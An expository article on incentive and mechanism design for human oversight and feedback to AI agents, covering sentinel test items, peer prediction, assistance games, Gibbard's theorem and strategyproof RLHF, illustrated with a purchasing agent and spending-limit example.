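Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations where people label data with an AI's help and researchers use the labels to estimate a statistic. The method also chooses which items to send to people, favouring those where the AI's prediction is likely to be furthest off. On a survey about American presidential candidates, it cost about 80% less than three other methods to estimate approval with the same precision. On protein data, it cost about 70% less. No human workers took part, so these savings depend on people responding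 to bonuses as the model predicts. In a further test, the simulated workers put in only 25 to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the others.

### What test items cannot do

Sentinels work only if the supervisor cannot recognise them, because the supervisor's effort on a task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If they put this probability at 0.08 for ordinary tasks instead of 0.1, their effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and it falls to zero if they can always recognise a sentinel. The organisation can create sentinels by altering the AI's suggestions, as long as the errors look natural, or it can reuse real mistakes that someone corrected earlier, if it has enough of them.

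Some questions cannot be sentinels because the organisation does not know the answer. Only the supervisor knows the right spending limit, so they can tell that a question about it is not a test.

The method also requires the agent to mislead the supervisor. The organisation can reduce this problem by announcing the share of false suggestions in advance, as Yin and colleagues assume it does. Before anyone acts on the suggestions, the organisation still has to remove any false ones that the supervisor missed. The supervisor may also come to trust the agent less, even when its suggestions are correct.

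Finally, the bonus rewards effort, but the supervisor may still have an interest in the outcome. Suppose the agent overstates how much orders have grown, and a careful supervisor who wants a higher limit notices. With one sentinel in ten tasks and an AI error rate of 0.01, there is a 92% chance that the false figure is a test, so correcting it is worth about $4.59 in expected bonus. If the supervisor says nothing, there is an 8% chance that the error is real and raises the limit. A supervisor who would gain more than about $56 from a higher limit therefore does better to say nothing. If the supervisor can tell that the figure is not a test, even a small gain is enough to make saying nothing the better choice.

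*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to test whether reviewers' judgement is getting worse. It also recommends *role separation*, which means choosing a reviewer who does not benefit if the AI's output is approved. In the purchasing example, someone from another department could review the figures that affect the limit.

### Paying people to agree

If the organisation knows none of the answers, it can compare the answers of several people. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed this idea, called *peer prediction*, for ratings of products and sellers. Each rater reports an impression, and the system uses it to predict another rater's report. The system then pays the first rater according to the prediction's accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule.

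Suppose that two warehouse managers rate a new supplier, which is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that each manager's impression is right 80% of the time. If one manager has a good impression, the probability that the other does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The system therefore predicts a 68% chance that the other manager will report "reliable" if the first reports "reliable", and a 32% chance if the first reports "unreliable". The table shows a manager's average payment under the quadratic rule.

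| What the managers do | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.78 |
| This manager reports the opposite of their impression, the other is honest | 0.65 |
| Both always report "reliable" | 0.90 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, because a manager who expects the other to be honest loses by lying. Always reporting "reliable" is also an equilibrium and pays more, but neither manager then has to look at the supplier, and the organisation learns nothing. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, found that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays most, and showed how to change the method slightly so that it is. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) cites these other equilibria as one reason why few organisations use peer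 prediction. Another is that the method requires advance knowledge of how people's impressions are related.

Newer methods compare answers to several questions. For example, the organisation could measure how often two managers agree about the same supplier, then subtract how often one manager's rating of a supplier matches the other's rating of a different one. Honest managers would score 68% − 50% = 18 points, while managers who always say "reliable" would score 100% − 100% = 0. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies payments that average zero when answers are unrelated and never rise when someone distorts their own answers, however the two people's impressions are related. It proves that with yes-or-no answers and a fixed number of questions, such payments require both people to answer at least four of the same questions.

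These methods can still fail if both managers see the AI's suggestions. If the AI suggests "reliable" half the time and both managers copy it, they score 100% − 50% = 50 points, far more than they would for honest work. Yin and colleagues' incentive collapse result also covers payments for agreement.

Other versions of peer prediction ask for more than a single rating. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Honesty then maximises the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, asks people to rank several items and rewards them for each pair they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. This could suit the human feedback used to train language models, which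 often consists of comparisons between answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer.

Even a few reliable checks may be worth more than these comparisons. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's work and teaching assistants who can regrade some of it. The simplest scheme sometimes rewards a student according to how the grade they gave compares with an assistant's, and otherwise gives them a fixed reward. It gives stronger incentives for honesty than many kinds of peer prediction and requires less work from the assistants. An organisation could do the same by having an accountant review a few of its supervisors' figures. If all the supervisors exaggerate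 because they want higher limits, the review could also expose this, whereas paying them for agreement would reward it.

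## Agents that learn their task from one supervisor or from several

An organisation needs checks and payments because its supervisor's goals may differ from the organisation's. This problem disappears if the agent's task is to do whatever the supervisor wants, because the supervisor then gains nothing by misleading the agent. The problem returns when the agent has to learn from several people who disagree.

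### A goal that only the human knows

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out what people want by watching what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with it. An agent that adopted the goals it observed would start to want coffee itself after watching people reach for it every morning. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who wants help making coffee would rather explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is.

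Their alternative is the assistance game, in which a human and an agent both receive the payoff

R(s, a_H, a_A; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_A are the actions of the human and the agent, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the agent starts with only a probability for each possible θ and learns more about θ from what the human does.

Suppose the human can report θ and the agent believes the report. If the report is true, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff for the real θ, so a false report can't lead to a better action for either of them. In the purchasing example, this corresponds to a supervisor with no bias. The payoff can include anything the human cares about, such as the trouble of answering.

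### Why the human should teach

A human who shares a payoff with an agent should not necessarily act as if the agent were absent. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the agent watches. The agent then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the agent expects the human to make two of whichever item they value more, and one of each only if they value both equally. The table shows what happens if θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more.

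| Human makes | Worth | Agent then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.10 in the second. Making one of each is the human's best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). This choice is strategic, but the agent benefits from it as much as the human does.

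Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid while the robot learns which areas are valuable. A human acting as an expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while one who was teaching visited both good areas, and the robot learned more about the rest of the grid. Across 500 random sets of preferences, teaching gave better results on all three measures. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even if the program assumes they do not.

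### Should the agent expect to be taught?

An agent that expects a human to teach it can infer more from each action, but it can also infer too much. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that does not know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a *literal* human, who just wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement. A *pedagogic* human, who wants to teach the robot, always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

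Suppose the robot assigns a 1/2 chance to grass being allowed, and then sees the human take the pavement. It lowers this chance to 1/3 if it assumes the human is literal, and to zero if it assumes the human is pedagogic. If the human is actually literal, the pedagogic assumption has made the robot certain on weak evidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that one kind of mistake is never worse than the other. If U(human, robot) is the shared payoff, then

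U(pedagogic, expects pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects pedagogic)

The first and third steps hold because a robot does best when its assumption about the human is right. The second holds because, when the robot expects literal behaviour, a pedagogic human by definition does at least as well as a literal one. So, whatever the task, a robot that wrongly expects a literal human does at least as well as one that wrongly expects a pedagogic human.

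They tested this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Half of the conditions rewarded people only for their own route, and the other half also rewarded them for the points scored by a learner who would see that route. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the robot that expected literal behaviour did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the robot that expected teaching did no better than the other robot even with people who were trying to teach.

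This may be partly because people teach less consistently than the model assumes. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. But the robot that expected teaching was still more accurate, so the mix cannot explain the whole result.

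A more accurate model of people did not help the robot either. A model can gain accuracy by predicting common actions that already make the person's wishes obvious, while getting wrong the ambiguous actions for which the robot needs it most. A purchasing agent could have the same problem even if its answer model predicts most of the supervisor's replies correctly.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

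Two parties that want the same thing may still lack a common code. Suppose a supervisor has eight possible needs each week and four buttons to press, and the agent has eight possible responses. There are 4^8 ways to assign needs to buttons and 8^4 ways to assign buttons to responses, so there are about 268 million combinations.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how the two sides can find a good combination by playing T rounds. In each round the human sees the current need and acts, the agent sees only the action and responds, and both see their shared reward. They measure success by *assistance regret*:

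α × (total reward of the best fixed combination) − (total reward actually earned)

Their algorithms achieve this with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and regret that grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). The guaranteed maximum for the average shortfall per round, measured against 63% of the best possible reward, therefore shrinks as the rounds go on, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides agree in advance on a code that lets the human tell the agent which plan to adopt through a sequence of actions, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, and halving the maximum takes only about four times as many rounds.

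Each added pairing of a button and a response contributes less than the one before, so the algorithms can find a good set of pairings without trying every set. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the optimal value in general, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not. The human rarely changes plans, and the agent adapts quickly when they do.

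These guarantees require the human to follow the prescribed algorithm, which few supervisors would do. They also require the needs to be independent of earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning the best assistance has fundamental limits when the needs depend on earlier rounds.

### When the payoff is really shared

An assistance game assumes that the right outcome is the one the supervisor wants. This holds when an agent orders a desk chair for the supervisor's own office from a budget set aside for the chair, so the supervisor has no reason to describe a chair they don't want. The assumption fails for three other kinds of task.

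In one case, the agent is learning a fact. If it has to forecast late deliveries, its success depends on when the supplier delivers, whatever the supervisor would like it to believe. A supervisor who wants more stock in the warehouse may report a 60% chance of delay while believing the chance is 30%.

Following an organisation's aims is a different task from learning what one supervisor wants. The right spending limit is $400, but an agent built for an assistance game would learn that the supervisor wants $500 and set that. The agent would be working as designed, and the result would be the same as letting a biased supervisor choose the limit in the cheap-talk game. If the supervisor also wanted to remain indispensable, the agent would treat that as part of its task too.

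The assumption also fails if the agent has to serve people other than its supervisor. An agent that schedules deliveries for three departments but learns from one supervisor will give that supervisor's department the best times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises a similar concern about models trained on pooled ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors, because those ratings may not reflect what society prefers. The ratings can differ from society's preferences even if every contractor answers honestly.

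Economists study conflicts like these as *principal–agent problems*, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that AI is different because a machine goes wrong only when it doesn't know the correct reward, and a designer who knew that reward could program it in. This is true of the purchasing agent, but the agent depends on a supervisor who has their own desires.

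### Three supervisors and one limit

Suppose three supervisors share one spending limit. They want $200, $500 and $900, and each prefers the limit to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the agent asks all three and takes the average, honest answers give $533. The third supervisor can raise this to $567 by reporting $1,000, the highest figure allowed. To get the full $900, they would have to report

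3 × $900 − $200 − $500 = $2,000

The first supervisor can respond by reporting $0. The average is then $500, but two of the three reports no longer show what anyone wants.

If the agent takes the median, or middle figure, it sets the limit at $500. The third supervisor cannot raise the limit, because any report above $500 leaves the median unchanged and any report below $500 lowers it. Likewise, the first supervisor cannot lower the limit, and the second already has the limit they want. Each supervisor therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

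Using the median instead of the average adds little to the total squared distance from the three preferred limits. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the total is 0.250 for the median and 0.247 for the average, which gives the minimum. But the supervisors are honest only about what they want. If all three want limits $100 above the right ones for their departments, the median will be too high as well. As with a single biased supervisor, subtracting $100 would not correct this.

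### Gibbard's theorem

The median works because the possible limits lie on a line and everyone prefers limits closer to their own. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. For other choices, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. The theorem concerns *straightforward* rules, under which everyone has a strategy at least as good as any other, whatever the rest do. If people may have any preferences, a straightforward rule that involves no chance must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person dictate the result.

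Gibbard extended the theorem in 1978 to rules that involve chance. He showed that any straightforward rule of this kind must be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two possible outcomes or let a single person choose.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, preferences are unrestricted and there are no payments. A mechanism can avoid it when one of these conditions doesn't hold. A yes-or-no vote has only two outcomes, the median relies on restricted preferences, and the payments in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction make bidders care about more than who gets what.

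An ordinary vote has none of these protections. Suppose three supervisors vote for supplier A, B or C, and the agent breaks ties at random. The first votes for A and the second for B. The third values C at 0.5, B at 0.4 and A at 0.1. The third supervisor does better by voting for B, which then wins and is worth 0.4 to them, than by voting honestly for C, which produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average.

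### People who mislead by example

People can also misrepresent their preferences through their actions. Fickinger and colleagues simulated two humans who each showed a robot one route through a grid. The robot inferred a single set of preferences from both routes and acted on it. The researchers then approximated the best route for the second human to show. This was the second human's honest route when the first had fairly similar preferences, but a route the second human would not otherwise have taken when the first cared about something entirely different.

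Later that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed in another paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, how such a human can find a misleading route. The robot in effect averages what it sees, so the human works out what they would have to show to bring the average to where they want it, just as the third supervisor arrived at $2,000. The human then shows the available route closest to that. The time a computer needs to do this grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so the robot's designer cannot rely on manipulation being too difficult.

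The human in this method has to know what the others will show. A supervisor who does not know this can still exaggerate in the direction they want to move the agent, as Tay's users did when they sent Microsoft's chatbot extremely racist messages.

### Honesty through real work

A false demonstration can be costly if it is also real work. If people choose a worse option to mislead the agent, they have to live with that option while they demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues' later paper gives each person the utility

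β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the agent does)

Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, and each person demonstrates a single choice. Choosing anything but their favourite lowers their reward by at least β, and influencing the agent can raise it by at most M. If β is greater than M, they do best by choosing their favourite. In the paper's grid experiment, the strategic human became honest when β was above about 100, and the total reward of both humans rose considerably.

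As an example with a smaller β, suppose each supervisor in the supplier vote places one order of their own with the supplier they vote for. This order matters as much to them as the agent's later one, so β is 1.

| Third supervisor's choice | Own order | Agent's order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (honest) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, without the supervisors' own orders, a third of all possible preferences in such a vote would give a person a reason to vote strategically. With those orders, the share falls to a ninth, so voting honestly is in a person's interest more often.

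More demonstrations strengthen the incentive to vote honestly. In the earlier paper, the agent counts the supplier that each supervisor used most often over T rounds as that supervisor's vote. To cast a false vote, a supervisor has to use a worse supplier about half the time. If the best supplier is worth at most C to them and at least ε more than the next best, they do best to vote honestly once T exceeds 2C/ε. With C at $1,000 and ε at $100, this takes more than 20 rounds.

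That figure assumes that the agent places only one order afterwards. If its choice applies to 100 orders, the supervisors need more than 2,000 orders of their own. This protection weakens as the agent takes over more of the work, and an organisation usually wants it to take over most of it.

Demonstrations can also help because they have social consequences for the people who give them. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the chatbot Tay would not have learned racist language if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter accounts, because users would have had more to lose.

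Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. The paper therefore proposes an agent that rewards people only for options they have not chosen before, which leads them to reveal their full rankings.

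### Strategic labelers of language models

Developers usually adapt language models to people's preferences through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Labelers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), labelers become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their preferences, so developers should design data collection with labelers' incentives in mind.

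In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They show that existing methods, including some designed for people with diverse preferences, are not strategyproof. One of their examples can be restated as a choice between two suppliers. Supplier A scores 0.5 on both price and speed, and supplier B scores 0.75 on price and 0 on speed. The agent adds up each supplier's value to three supervisors.

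| Supervisor | Cares about | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Price only | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second | Speed only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | Half price, half speed | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 1.125 |

If everyone is honest, the agent chooses A. But the first supervisor can claim to dislike speed as much as they like low prices. A then appears to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to 1.0 and the agent chooses B.

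The damage can be much greater. A single labeler can claim to care strongly about a feature that nobody values, and so make the model choose an answer that has a lot of this feature but is almost worthless to everyone.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of labelers. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them. All ten share a second choice worth almost 1 to each, so its total value is almost 10. Every other answer is worth almost nothing to them. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method must rely on one labeler as dictator, on pairs of outcomes fixed in advance, or on a lottery between these. A dictator would choose their own favourite, which has a total value of about 1. A fixed pair is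 unlikely to include the shared second choice if there are many possible answers.

As with the spending limit, restrictions on preferences can avoid this result. The researchers' method assumes that each labeler's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as length or politeness, and that the model can vary each feature independently. It has three steps:

1. It estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
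2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labelers. The margins of error make this a range.
3. It chooses the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable medians in that range.

In the supplier example, the median weights are 0.5 for price and 0.5 for speed. If the first supervisor claims a weight of −1 for speed instead of 0, the median weight for speed is still 0.5, and the agent still chooses A.

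With perfect estimates, the method is exactly strategyproof. In practice, an estimate may have the wrong sign, and a labeler can gain slightly by exaggerating to prevent this. If each labeler makes n comparisons and there are d features, the maximum gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so making four times as many comparisons halves it. This bound requires the comparisons to cover all the kinds of answer the model might give.

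The loss compared with the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding labelers reduces the first term, because the median comes closer to the average, but increases the second. A developer who recruits more labelers also needs more comparisons from each. The first term is valid only if the labelers' weights are a random sample from one population, so it would not apply to two opposed camps of very unequal size.

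### Menus that nobody can enlarge

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask what strategyproof methods have in common, leaving aside how to estimate preferences. They build on an older result by Barberà and Peleg. A method is strategyproof if and only if it gives each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports and always selects that person's favourite option from it.

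If the first two of the three supervisors report $200 and $500, the third can bring the median to any figure from $200 to $500. An honest report of $900 gives them $500, the best figure in that range. Under averaging, the third supervisor can bring the result to any figure from $233 to $567. An honest report gives them only $533, so they have a reason to lie to get $567.

Listing every strategyproof method is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options, so Wojtowicz and colleagues study particular kinds of method. In one, people vote separately on each pair of answers that the model will have to choose between. The votes don't measure how strongly people feel, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Each vote has only two outcomes, which is an exception to Gibbard's theorem, and people's preferences about different choices add up.

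Another kind is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person by lot and follows their preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only if they are picked. The developer does not have to hold a lottery, because a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery would. However, the method ignores compromises. For the three supervisors, it would set $200, $500 or $900 with equal probability, and the total squared distance from their preferred limits would average 0.493, almost twice as much as with the median.
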